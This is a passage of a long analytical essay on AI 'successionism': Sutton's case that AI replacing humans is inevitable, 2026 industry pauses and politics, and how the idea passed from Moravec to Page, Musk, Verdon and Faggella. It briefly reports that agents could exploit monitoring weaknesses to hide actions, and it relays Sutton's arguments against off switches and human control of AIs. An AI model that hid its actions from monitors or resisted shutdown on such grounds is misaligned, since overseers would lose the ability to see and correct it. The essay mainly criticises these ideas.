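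These pauses show that a company can stop for a while without a world authority telling it to. They are much weaker evidence that companies can stop together, because each acted alone and neither intended to stop for good. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". This is Sutton's problem on a small scale, but companies can reduce their uncertainty about rivals, for instance by letting in outside inspectors, without agreeing on how to run the world.

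For now, outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, on Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because its October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

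A six-week delay is also small compared with how much the work has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even if all that work had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks did before.

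Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the delay was announced, eleven days after the company went public. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors approved, but it is slight evidence against the idea that the market will ruin any company that slows down.

The nearest thing to joint action came on 12 September, when Amodei published the first of his two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Rivals could evidently agree quickly, at least in words, but acting on the agreement was harder. Huamani and Chan (2026),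 in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, but that competition had driven much of their progress and two of them were preparing to sell shares. The companies therefore made their proposals depend on one another and, to some extent, on the government.

President Trump turned them down two days later. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (AP, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and wants the United States to win it with as little regulation as possible.

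Trump's refusal is the best evidence from 2026 for Sutton's first claim. The companies had asked for help in slowing down, and the leader of the country where they are based refused. But his refusal does not show that slowing down is impossible, because he could have decided otherwise and voters can replace a president. After big Democratic gains in the November midterm elections, Congress became more likely to pass AI safety laws, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

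Trump has also cooperated with China on some risks. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that in late September the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that when Trump met Xi Jinping in China in November, the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the same trip Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". So the two countries have begun to coordinate on war and accidents, but not on how fast anyone builds AI.

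Six American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, and on 3 December they accepted dates for carrying it out (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They are to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on human control of AI in November 2027. None of these measures would stop anyone from building superintelligence, though the auditors might give the companies some of the information about one another that OpenAI said it lacked.

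Amodei accepts part of the inevitability argument. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) disagrees on both counts. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and then negotiate very hard. If China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

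Nobody has yet tried what Lifland recommends, so nobody knows whether it would work. Sutton's argument depends on a lasting halt being impossible, and the events of 2026 only make one look unlikely.

### Does the most intelligent thing always win?

Sutton told Patel that he likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Under this definition, the claim that intelligence gains power is somewhat plausible. Money, energy and allies help with most goals, so a system that is very good at achieving goals will often have a reason to acquire them.

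But "the computational part" implies that there are other parts, such as legal rights, physical access and other people's trust. The most intelligent people in a country rarely run it. The physicists of the Manhattan Project understood the atomic bomb better than anyone, but when Leo Szilard and dozens of his colleagues petitioned President Truman in 1945 to limit its use, the petition never reached him.

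Sutton could answer that differences between people are small. Humans are much more intelligent than chimpanzees, and chimpanzees now survive only where humans let them. This is a better comparison for superintelligence, and it should worry anyone who hopes to stay in charge of machines far more intelligent than they are. But unlike chimpanzees, which had no say in the creation of humans, people can still design these machines, choose what they want and decide whether to create them, or at least try to.

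A powerful AI might also win power for its owner, for example by earning a fortune and handing it over, so succession requires the AI to keep what it wins or to stop taking orders. In an essay published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that humans might lose control of even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Containing such a system would be hard. In October METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents far from superintelligent could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

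Sutton's claim about power may be roughly right, though "inevitable" is too strong. But Altman, Brockman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, largely share his view of what superintelligence would do and treat it as a reason not to let AI get so far ahead, which is an argument against his claim that researchers won't stop at human level. Altman and Brockman concluded that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Wang found it hard to imagine humanity controlling something a thousand times smarter, and concluded that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

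These statements come from people whose companies are still building more capable models, and those people may not live up to them. But Sutton's argument assumes that nobody who could stop would want to. The more convincing his claim about power is, the more reason people who could stop have to want to stop.

### From "will" to "should"

Even if all four claims are true and succession is inevitable, it does not follow that people should embrace it. In the abstract for a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton wrote that people can regard AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced" bravely and proudly. To reach that conclusion, he needs a further premise, such as that whatever the universe is bound to produce is good.

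People don't generally take pride in something just because it is inevitable. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody thinks this should fill us with pride. In the interview, Sutton described cosmic history as a series of stages, from dust to stars, planets, life and now designed minds. But later stages are not necessarily better, since one of them will be the burning out of the last stars.

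Sutton also had reasons for optimism that don't depend on inevitability. He told Patel that understanding the mind would be a great success for science and the humanities, after thousands of years of trying. He also thought the state of the world was "pretty bad", so he was open to change. Patel answered that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s would still have wanted to know what the change would be before accepting it. This is a good answer, because dissatisfaction is a reason to want something better, not to accept any change, such as the one the Bolsheviks offered. Patel had just accepted all four of Sutton's claims, so he thinks succession is coming but has not decided to welcome it.

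Sutton also said it was "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified because they are not us. Moravec thought machines *were* our children and concluded that we should be glad when they outdid us. If people can choose whether to regard machines as their children, kinship can't oblige them to celebrate.

The claim that succession will happen supports "do not resist" only if resistance would achieve too little to be worthwhile, and inevitability alone doesn't show that. Every patient will die one day, but doctors still treat pneumonia, because it matters when people die and how much they suffer first. People who can't prevent succession may still be able to delay it, or affect what the machines value and how they treat the remaining humans. Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, so he can't think its inevitability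 leaves people with nothing worth fighting for.

The claim that succession would be good also does not imply that people should not resist it. Someone might look forward to a future run by wise machines and still resist a company that was rushing to build foolish ones. They might also think the outcome is good but believe that nobody has the right to impose it on people who object. To rule out resistance, a successionist would have to show that the particular succession on offer is good, that resisting it would not lead to a better one, and that the people who lose by it have no right to refuse.

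### Telling people not to resist

It is odd to urge people not to resist something they can't affect, so when Sutton said in 2023 that "we should not resist succession", he presumably thought resistance would make some difference.

The best reply is that resistance could make the transition worse without preventing it. In de Garis's war, an extreme example, billions of people may die if the Terrans attack, and the Cosmists may build artilects anyway. Less dramatically, the most careful developers might stop while reckless ones carried on and built the first superintelligence. Amodei has a similar worry about authoritarian states. Someone who expects succession to happen either way could reasonably ask people to put up with it peacefully.

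This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also implies that what people do will affect how succession turns out. If they can make it worse, they can probably make it better too. A surprise attack on a laboratory is very different from a treaty with inspectors or a six-week delay to improve security. The reply is a good argument against the attack, but anyone who uses it against the treaty or the delay must show that they would also do harm.

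Sutton objects to restrictions on AI mainly on political grounds. In his 2025 talk, he included letters calling for a pause, attempts to align AI with people's goals and limits on computing power among the many calls for "centralized control", which he thought were driven by fear. He preferred "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work to their mutual benefit, though he added that humans often "suck" at it. He has reason to fear that a body powerful enough to control all AI might abuse its power. But his argument for inevitability suggests that such a body is impossible, in which case he has little need to warn against it. An agreement between rivals with different goals to slow down because each would be safer also looks a lot like decentralized cooperation.

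Near the end of the interview, Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. But if succession is inevitable, people can't refuse it, so it is imposed on them, and by his own standard they have good reason to object.

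## How the ideas reached the 2020s

Sutton and Moravec both compared intelligent machines to humanity's children, and both thought nobody could stop them. Sutton may have got his views from Moravec, but people can also come up with this comparison on their own. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the scientist looks forward to creating a new species that will owe him more gratitude than any child owes its father.

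Better evidence would be a citation, an acknowledgement by the later writer that he had read the earlier one, or a record that the two had met. Shared unusual wording is also evidence, since two writers are unlikely to choose it independently. A writer who calls machines "mind children" has almost certainly heard of Moravec, though one who just calls them "children" may not have.

Even when two people share unusual wording, it can come from an older source they both knew. According to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), Musk said on a podcast on 1 December 2026 that his company was creating its Optimus robots in our image and that, to Optimus, we are the gods. Moravec had described future machines as "built in our image and likeness". Musk need not have read Moravec, because both were echoing the Book of Genesis.

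### Sutton and Moravec

On 7 July 2023 Sutton gave a keynote called *AI Succession* at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to a copy of his list of talks on the blog fishpoint. The *Jacobin* article *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes him as saying that month that AI "could displace us from existence". Sutton appears to have been quoting Moravec's *Robot*, though readers could not tell this from the article. Moravec wrote in that book that intelligent machines could quickly "displace us from existence", and that he was "not as alarmed as many" by this because he considered them our progeny.

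Sutton had known Moravec's work for at least eight years. In January 2015 he spoke at a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, and his slides for *Creating Human-level AI*, apparently from that talk, include a 1998 chart of computing power with Moravec's name on it. Sutton did not credit Moravec in the slides with the idea of succession. He divided the history of life into an "Age of Replicators", in which things that copy themselves are the most prominent, and an "Age of Design", in which designed things are. Moravec's genetic takeover is much the same story, but Richard Dawkins had made the word "replicator" famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and Sutton could have developed the idea of succession from Dawkins's work without Moravec's. Sutton and Moravec were both students at Stanford in the 1970s, though they may never have met.

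The evidence is therefore very good that Sutton read Moravec and used his words, and weaker that Moravec persuaded him. One of Sutton's main arguments hardly appears in Moravec at all. In the 2015 slides he defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He said slavery was wrong and also didn't work in the long run, because "super-intelligent slaves" would become "super-intelligent adversaries". He told the audience to lose their sense of entitlement and to include AIs in their circle of empathy. Moravec, by contrast, was content for robots to start out as slaves. (By Sutton's own definition, an AI that wanted to do its job would not be a slave, so the argument depends on what its makers lead it to want.)

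Sutton also compares AIs to children, but mainly to argue that people should stop controlling them, rather than retire and make way as the parents do in Moravec's version. In an exchange that Slashdot reproduces, he asked Price whether a parent would want an off switch for a child who misbehaved. In Toronto in June 2023, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton proposed that people might treat some AIs more like citizens than tools, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.

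In Canada that summer he was also more reassuring than Moravec. Taproot Edmonton's *The Pulse* (2023) reported that around the start of June he suggested fears of human extinction were unfounded and predicted that "mostly good things" would keep happening. Five weeks later he repeated Moravec's line about machines displacing us from existence, and so adopted a much harsher forecast.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks with memory, has a better claim to have started independently. He has often said that since he was about 15 he has wanted to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. He turned 15 in 1978, ten years before Moravec's *Mind Children* came out. He also tells audiences that humans should not think of themselves as the crown of creation, and that there is beauty in being part of a process that leads the universe towards greater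 complexity. If he remembers correctly, Moravec probably did not inspire his ambition. His reasons for not minding what happens to humans could have come later, and other people's arguments could have influenced them.

### What Page told Musk, and when

Larry Page, who co-founded Google, has never published his views on succession. Most of what is known about them comes from an argument he had with Elon Musk at Musk's party in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce the risks from powerful technologies, was there and describes the evening in *Life 3.0* (2017). Tegmark writes that over dinner Page told him that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk debated the future of AI until the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened.

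Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He also thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay all this, or that the military would take AI over. Musk pressed him on how he could be sure that digital minds would spare what people value. Page sometimes called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who treats a life form as inferior because it is made of silicon.

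Other accounts give different dates. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, relaying a *New York Times* report, places the argument at a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday. Musk turned 44 on 28 June 2015, so this fits Tegmark's date if the party was three weeks late. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a very similar argument at a birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013, and the Slashdot excerpts from Price's essay give the year as 2017. The 2017 date must be a mistake, since Tegmark's book came out that year. Isaacson may have misdated the same evening, or Page and Musk may have had the argument more than once. Tegmark is the best witness for July 2015, because he was present and remembered the day.

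Tegmark is less reliable on Page's exact words. His summary of Page, with its talk of freeing digital minds rather than enslaving them, sounds a lot like Sutton's slides from that January. Page might have heard Sutton's argument from someone who attended the Puerto Rico conference. But Tegmark organised that conference, heard both men, and wrote about them two years later under his own heading of "digital utopians", so some of the resemblance may come from him.

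The origin of Page's insult, "speciesist", is clearer. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 to criticise experiments on animals, and Peter Singer made it famous. Minsky had made nearly the same accusation in 1993, when he called Horgan a racist, but Page didn't need to get it from Minsky, because writers on animal ethics already used a better word for it.

Tegmark writes that *Mind Children* "inspired a whole generation of digital utopians", and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil continued the tradition. He does not say that Page read the book. Page was personally involved in Google's hiring of Kurzweil in 2012, so he at least knew someone who had thoroughly absorbed Moravec's work. This is good evidence that such ideas could have reached him, but it does not show that he first encountered them this way.

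### The bootloader

The phrase "biological bootloader" is easier to trace, and it goes back to Musk. His worried post about the boot loader dates from August 2014. That same week he recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the danger of losing control of AI, which cites Moravec. Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, and two years later Altman used the phrase in his blog post about merging with machines. Since they had worked together and the image is so unusual, Altman very probably got it from Musk.

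Musk had feared a single outcome, but Altman offered a choice between that outcome and a merger. In the passage that Truthdig quotes, he also wrote, "We will be the first species ever to design our own descendants." Minsky had already expressed the hope of joining the machines, though Altman may not have taken it from him. Altman opened the post by saying that the date of the merge was a popular topic in Silicon Valley, so by 2017 someone there could pick up the idea in conversation without learning who had thought of it.

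Musk kept using the phrase, but his attitude is unclear. Early in 2026 he said flatly that humans *are* "just the 'biological bootloader' for digital superintelligence", according to The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026). In February the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a long interview that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survived, as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent (*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, 2026). In July Musk sounded more resigned. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* (2026), he put the chance that AI would contribute to human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent and said that since nobody could realistically stop it, the better response was to keep building and hope.

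In a post on 5 October, Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post as a recasting of his long-standing warning. In the December podcast, Gândul reports, he said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both flourish. Musk has evidently kept the "biological bootloader" phrase for twelve years without keeping the opinion that went with it, so using the same phrase is poor evidence that people endorse the same view.

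Moravec had used an image similar to Musk's bootloader when he called human society the machines' "biological scaffolding". Scaffolding and bootloaders are both no longer needed once they have done their job. Musk had written software since childhood and could easily have thought of the image himself, and there is no sign that he took it from Moravec.

### Verdon and Faggella

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* reproduces a passage from Verdon's notes on effective accelerationism (e/acc) in which he cites the physicist Jeremy England as his main source. England studies how matter can organise itself when energy flows through it. Verdon argues that the universe favours futures in which matter has become better at capturing energy and turning it into disorder. In his view, life and intelligence are very good at this, so the movement's purpose is to speed up the process. None of the earlier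 three argued from thermodynamics, but they would have recognised his conclusion, quoted in Vox, of "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Verdon's wording links him to Musk and to the extropians. He said he was working on "transducing the light of consciousness to inorganic matter", and "the light of consciousness" is one of Musk's favourite expressions. Musk talks about preserving that light as a reason to settle people on Mars, while Verdon used the phrase for a goal that doesn't require people. Verdon also named his computer-chip company Extropic. "Extropy" was the watchword of the extropians, a transhumanist movement that began in California in the late 1980s and gave Moravec an enthusiastic audience. The name makes it likely that Verdon knew of the movement, but we can't tell from it what he learned from them.

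The investors who took up e/acc drew on an even wider range of sources. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists "patron saints" who include Verdon (under his pseudonym), Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Land and the Italian Futurist poet Filippo Marinetti, but not Moravec, Minsky or de Garis. Not everyone enthusiastic about e/acc is a successionist. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that we "will always be the masters of technology", which is the opposite of succession.

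In September 2025 Faggella, who organises the Worthy Successor symposia, told an audience at the New York Academy of Sciences that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. According to Vox, he described humanity as a torch carrying its flame and said that AI might carry it further. He thought it silly to tie all our moral hopes for ever to "23 chromosomes" (humans have 23 pairs). He has also written of a successor "above man as man is above rodents", a line quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. De Garis made the same argument, that greater minds count for more, and he too compared humans to mice.

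The match with de Garis could still be a coincidence, because people who want to belittle humans often compare them to small animals. "Worthy successor" is also Moravec's phrase, but it is ordinary enough that Faggella could have come up with it himself. Faggella certainly had contact with Sutton, who was the guest on *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, the second episode of the Worthy Successor series on Faggella's podcast. They may have influenced each other, though Faggella did not convert Sutton, who had been defending succession in public since 2015.

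Only two of the seven people in the table below are best known as AI researchers, and one of them, Sutton, has recently become a founder as well. He and Khurram Javed have started Oak Lab, which, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, aims to build a mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

| Person | Role | Statement | Earlier argument | Evidence of transmission |
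|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Sutton | Researcher, now also a founder | "We should not resist succession" (2023) | Moravec: machines are our offspring, and nobody can stop them | Strong: he repeated Moravec's words and credited a chart to him |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Researcher | Humans are not the crown of creation | De Garis: greater minds matter more | Weak: he dates his ambition to about 1978 |
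| Larry Page | Owner | Digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution (2015) | Moravec: machines take over from genes | Indirect: he knew Kurzweil, who drew on Moravec |
| Sam Altman | Investor in 2017, now a chief executive | We can be a bootloader or merge with AI (2017) | Minsky: people turn into machines | Strong for Musk's phrase, none for Minsky |
| Elon Musk | Owner | Spreading superintelligence is success for a bootloader (2026) | Moravec: humans are scaffolding | None: he had used the image since 2014 |
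| Guillaume Verdon | Physicist and founder | No allegiance to the biological substrate | Moravec: culture can do without human bodies | Suggestive: his company's name recalls the extropians |
| Daniel Faggella | Organiser and market researcher | The successor should stand above us as we stand above rodents | De Garis: greater minds matter more | Weak for de Garis; direct contact with Sutton |

### Mailing lists, websites and conferences

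People could have come across Moravec's ideas through the extropians, even where no one can show that a particular person read him. The extropians ran a magazine, *Extropy*, and from 1991 a mailing list. The magazine published Moravec, and he spoke at their first conference in 1994. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argued on the list as young men. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, so people should build one as soon as possible. He abandoned this view within a few years and became the best-known opponent of building one.

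Yudkowsky and Bostrom had read the same things as the enthusiasts but were alarmed by them. When Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, he was passing on Moravec's forecast with a warning.

Kurzweil's website, which he launched in 2001, gave the older writers a new readership. It published de Garis's essay about gods and exterminators that year, and republished Minsky's *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* De Garis presented his idea of an artilect war at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), in Memphis in 2008. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who helped to organise the conference, published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. De Garis had been using the name Cosmist for years, but Russian philosophers who dreamed of immortality and space travel had used it long before him, so the title isn't proof that Goertzel drew only on de Garis.

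Sutton knew the AGI community and had mixed feelings about it. In his 2015 slides he described AGI as "a sort of outsider AI", whose researchers thought the mainstream had lost sight of its larger goals. He called this an insult that was "largely true", but added that AGI researchers had had more impact on public perceptions than on science. If he was right, they would have been good at spreading the idea that human obsolescence should be welcomed.

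The conference where he showed those slides may have mattered as much as any of these. Tegmark and his colleagues organised it to make AI safety respectable, and they banned the media so that people could speak freely. The group photograph includes Sutton, Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist later that year. The conference therefore brought one of the most eloquent advocates of succession together with several people who went on to build the most capable AI systems. Musk could have heard the talk, but he kept warning about AI for years afterwards, so any effect on him took a long time.

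Later writers have sometimes made the connections look closer than they were. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) discusses Page's remark alongside e/acc because *Business Insider* had run articles on both about a month apart. The comparison is fair, since both raise the question of whether it matters if digital minds replace humans, but it doesn't show that Verdon learned anything from Page.

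### Comfort as an explanation

Kulveit offers a different explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025). He argues that these ideas spread because they relieve discomfort. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument that much more powerful minds might escape human control, and they carry on anyway, though almost nobody sees themselves as the villain. Even without a catastrophe, it is sad to think that machines will outdo us at the things we are proud of, and people prefer to be on the winning side. Someone who decides that AI *ought* to replace us can stop feeling bad about all of this, because they can see AI's builders as heroes and humanity's loss as progress.

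Kulveit expects the pull to grow as human-level AI gets nearer, and to be strongest among people socially close to those building it.

Kulveit thinks cultures under this sort of pressure seldom invent ideas and mostly recombine old ones, and he quotes Moravec's "mind children" as one of the old ideas. On his account, Moravec could be the source of the idea even though discomfort explains why it caught on.

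However, as Kulveit acknowledges, people building AI have other ways to feel better about their work. They can tell themselves that it is better for the good guys to get there first, that they have to be close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk isn't very high. These justifications are more popular than successionism and much easier to explain to others. Discomfort may explain why people want a justification, but it doesn't explain why a few of them choose successionism. What they had read and whom they knew might explain that choice.

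Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking builders who hold the view when they first held it. If they usually believed it before they started building, the discomfort of building can't have been the cause. Researchers could also compare people who read the same books but went into different lines of work. If the reading explains the view, builders and non-builders should hold it about equally often. If Kulveit's theory is right, builders should hold it more often. But that would also happen if people who already liked the idea tended to go into AI, which is why it matters when builders first held the view.

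The few cases with known dates don't favour Kulveit's account much. Moravec endorsed the machines' victory when robots could barely clean a floor, and Schmidhuber's ambition goes back to his school days. Sutton was already defending succession in January 2015, and he gave the same odds of human-level AI by 2030 and 2040 then as in his 2025 talk, so the rapid progress in between doesn't seem to have driven his opinion. Musk fits the account better. He feared the outcome in 2014, founded his own AI company in 2023, and by July 2026 had reached what he called his "philosophical conclusion" that he should keep building. Teslarati reports that he also told *The Economist* he could go from exhilaration to terror about AI within a day, so he still seems uncomfortable.

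None of this bears on whether successionists are right. Kulveit says he set that question aside, though he thinks they are wrong. A commenter complained that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that one could write a very similar post about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had notes for such a post.

Kulveit also suggests that chatbots may spread these ideas, a channel the earlier writers didn't have. Chatbots that claim to be conscious, or talk about a partnership between humans and AI, may gain attention and protection from their users, who then pass the ideas on. AI companies work against this by training their assistants to seem harmless, and Kulveit isn't sure what the overall effect is. But developers also train these systems on enormous quantities of text, which presumably includes a good deal of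 Moravec and de Garis. A person could now pick up their arguments from a chatbot without reading either of them, meeting anyone who had, or seeing a name to cite, which would leave historians almost no evidence of how the ideas spread.

### How many people hold the view

Price called the view "a niche position in the AI world" that includes influential believers. Samuel, in Vox, wrote that it is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. The two accounts are largely compatible, because a few people can have a lot of influence. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Price interviewed for the essay excerpted on Slashdot, had heard AI researchers say over dinner that people should get out of the machines' way, and that having children makes people too committed to the human species. He thought that few of them believed it, but that those few "happen to be positioned in stations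 of great influence".

Samuel's evidence is also mainly about influence. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, as did people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. But people attend such events for many reasons. Brad Carson, a former congressman, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", which, if true, suggests that few people elsewhere share the room's view. Samuel also mentions that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and that Altman posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me." Tan also invested in Verdon's company, so his interest went beyond using the label. Altman was boasting about speed, and could have done so without wanting anyone replaced.

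Torres writes that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want digital beings to take over. This is probably close to the truth about the general public, but Torres cites no poll to support it. De Garis's audiences split almost evenly over whether to build artilects, though they had just listened to him speak for an hour, which may have influenced their answers.

No one seems to have surveyed AI researchers on whether they would welcome succession. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of their expectations, asking 2,778 researchers how likely various long-run effects of human-level AI were, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Its example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction, so a researcher who thought extinction would be fine had no obvious way to say so.

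## How close the endorsers stood to the machines

How close an endorser stood to the machines can mean how far off the endorser thought they were, what machines could do at the time, or what the endorser could do to bring better ones about. The three don't always go together. A blogger may expect superintelligence next year and have no influence over it, while the owner of an AI company may think it is decades away. Picturing Moravec and de Garis as speculating about machines that were safely far away, and today's successionists as the people building them, combines all three.

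### Five hours to cross a room

Moravec and de Garis both built machines for a living and saw this work as helping to bring about the successors they wrote about. Moravec told Platt that he spent most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to find its way across a room. By 1979 the Stanford Cart succeeded three times out of four, but took five hours to travel 90 feet. It rolled about a metre at a time, then stopped for ten minutes or more while a computer compared pictures taken from different positions, estimated how far away objects were and planned a path between them.

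The robots he built from 1980 were about ten times faster and more accurate, but they still failed without warning. A few misleading measurements could happen to agree, and the robot would calculate the wrong position with high confidence and drive into a wall. In 1984 he tried ultrasonic range finders that cost $10 each, and had the robot map the space around it as a grid instead of mapping individual objects. Each echo was weak evidence that some cells were empty and others occupied, and enough noisy readings together produced a reliable map.

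Moravec reported in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) that this method by then guided many of the laboratory robots that could find their own way around offices. He was extending it to three dimensions with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He planned a basketball-sized "navigation head", equipped with several cameras, that companies could fit to their forklifts and floor cleaners. In 2003 he helped found Seegrid, which sells driverless vehicles to factories and warehouses.

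People still use what Moravec built, but he didn't think he made much difference. He told Platt that people like him were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

De Garis was more ambitious but achieved less. At ATR he set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. His CAM-Brain Machine used chips that software could rewire. A string of bits controlled how simulated nerve fibres grew through a cube of cells, and the machine evolved better strings much faster than an ordinary computer could.

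The design allowed for about 75 million neurons, in some 64,000 networks of about a thousand each. Someone would still have had to decide what each network was for and how to connect them. De Garis hoped the finished brain would control a robot kitten, but it never did. He moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt in 2001, and then to Utah State University. In China he tried a cheaper version, evolving networks one at a time and combining them on an ordinary computer.

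When de Garis was having nightmares about artilects killing his descendants, his own machine could not control a toy cat. He retired in 2010 without having built an artificial brain, and today's AI systems owe little to his methods. Developers now train a network mainly by calculating how each connection should change to reduce the error, instead of evolving it as he did.

### Checking Moravec's forecasts

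Moravec had made bad forecasts before the ones he became known for. He told Platt that in the 1970s he thought an array of cheap microcomputers might match a human by the mid-1980s. Around 1978 he recalculated and decided it would take another 20 years and a supercomputer. So as a young man he thought human-level machines were perhaps a decade away, sooner than Sutton expects them now. He was no less keen on them then, which counts against the idea that the early endorsers were cheerful because the machines seemed remote.

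For his later forecasts, Moravec estimated how much computing a brain does. He began with the retina, which neuroscientists understood better than other large pieces of nervous tissue. Its circuits detect edges and movement in each of about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second. He knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second.

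Moravec then scaled his retina estimate up to the whole brain. In 1991 he estimated that a brain had the computing power of about ten thousand retinas, or ten trillion operations a second. In 1999 he noted that the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuits, and rounded the result up to 100 trillion. The tenfold increase came entirely from the scaling, since his figure for the retina had not changed.

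Moravec expected robots to reach human level in four generations. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he gave each generation a decade, and in 1999 he raised his estimates of the computing power the robots would need.

| Generation | Period | New ability | Instructions a second (1994 estimate) | Instructions a second (1999 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, like a reptile | 2000–2010 | Moving about and handling everyday objects | 1 billion | 5 billion |
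| Second, like a mouse | 2010–2020 | Learning from reward and punishment | 30 billion | 100 billion |
| Third, like a monkey | 2020–2030 | Rehearsing tasks in a simulated world | 1 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Fourth, like a human | 2030–2040 | Reasoning | 30 trillion | 100 trillion |

Moravec expected typical personal computers to take until about 2030 or 2040 to reach speeds that graphics cards have already reached. A $700 card passed ten trillion arithmetic operations a second in 2017, and a $2,000 card released in January 2025 performs about 100 trillion. The comparison is rough, because a graphics card reaches these speeds only by performing the same operation on many numbers at once.

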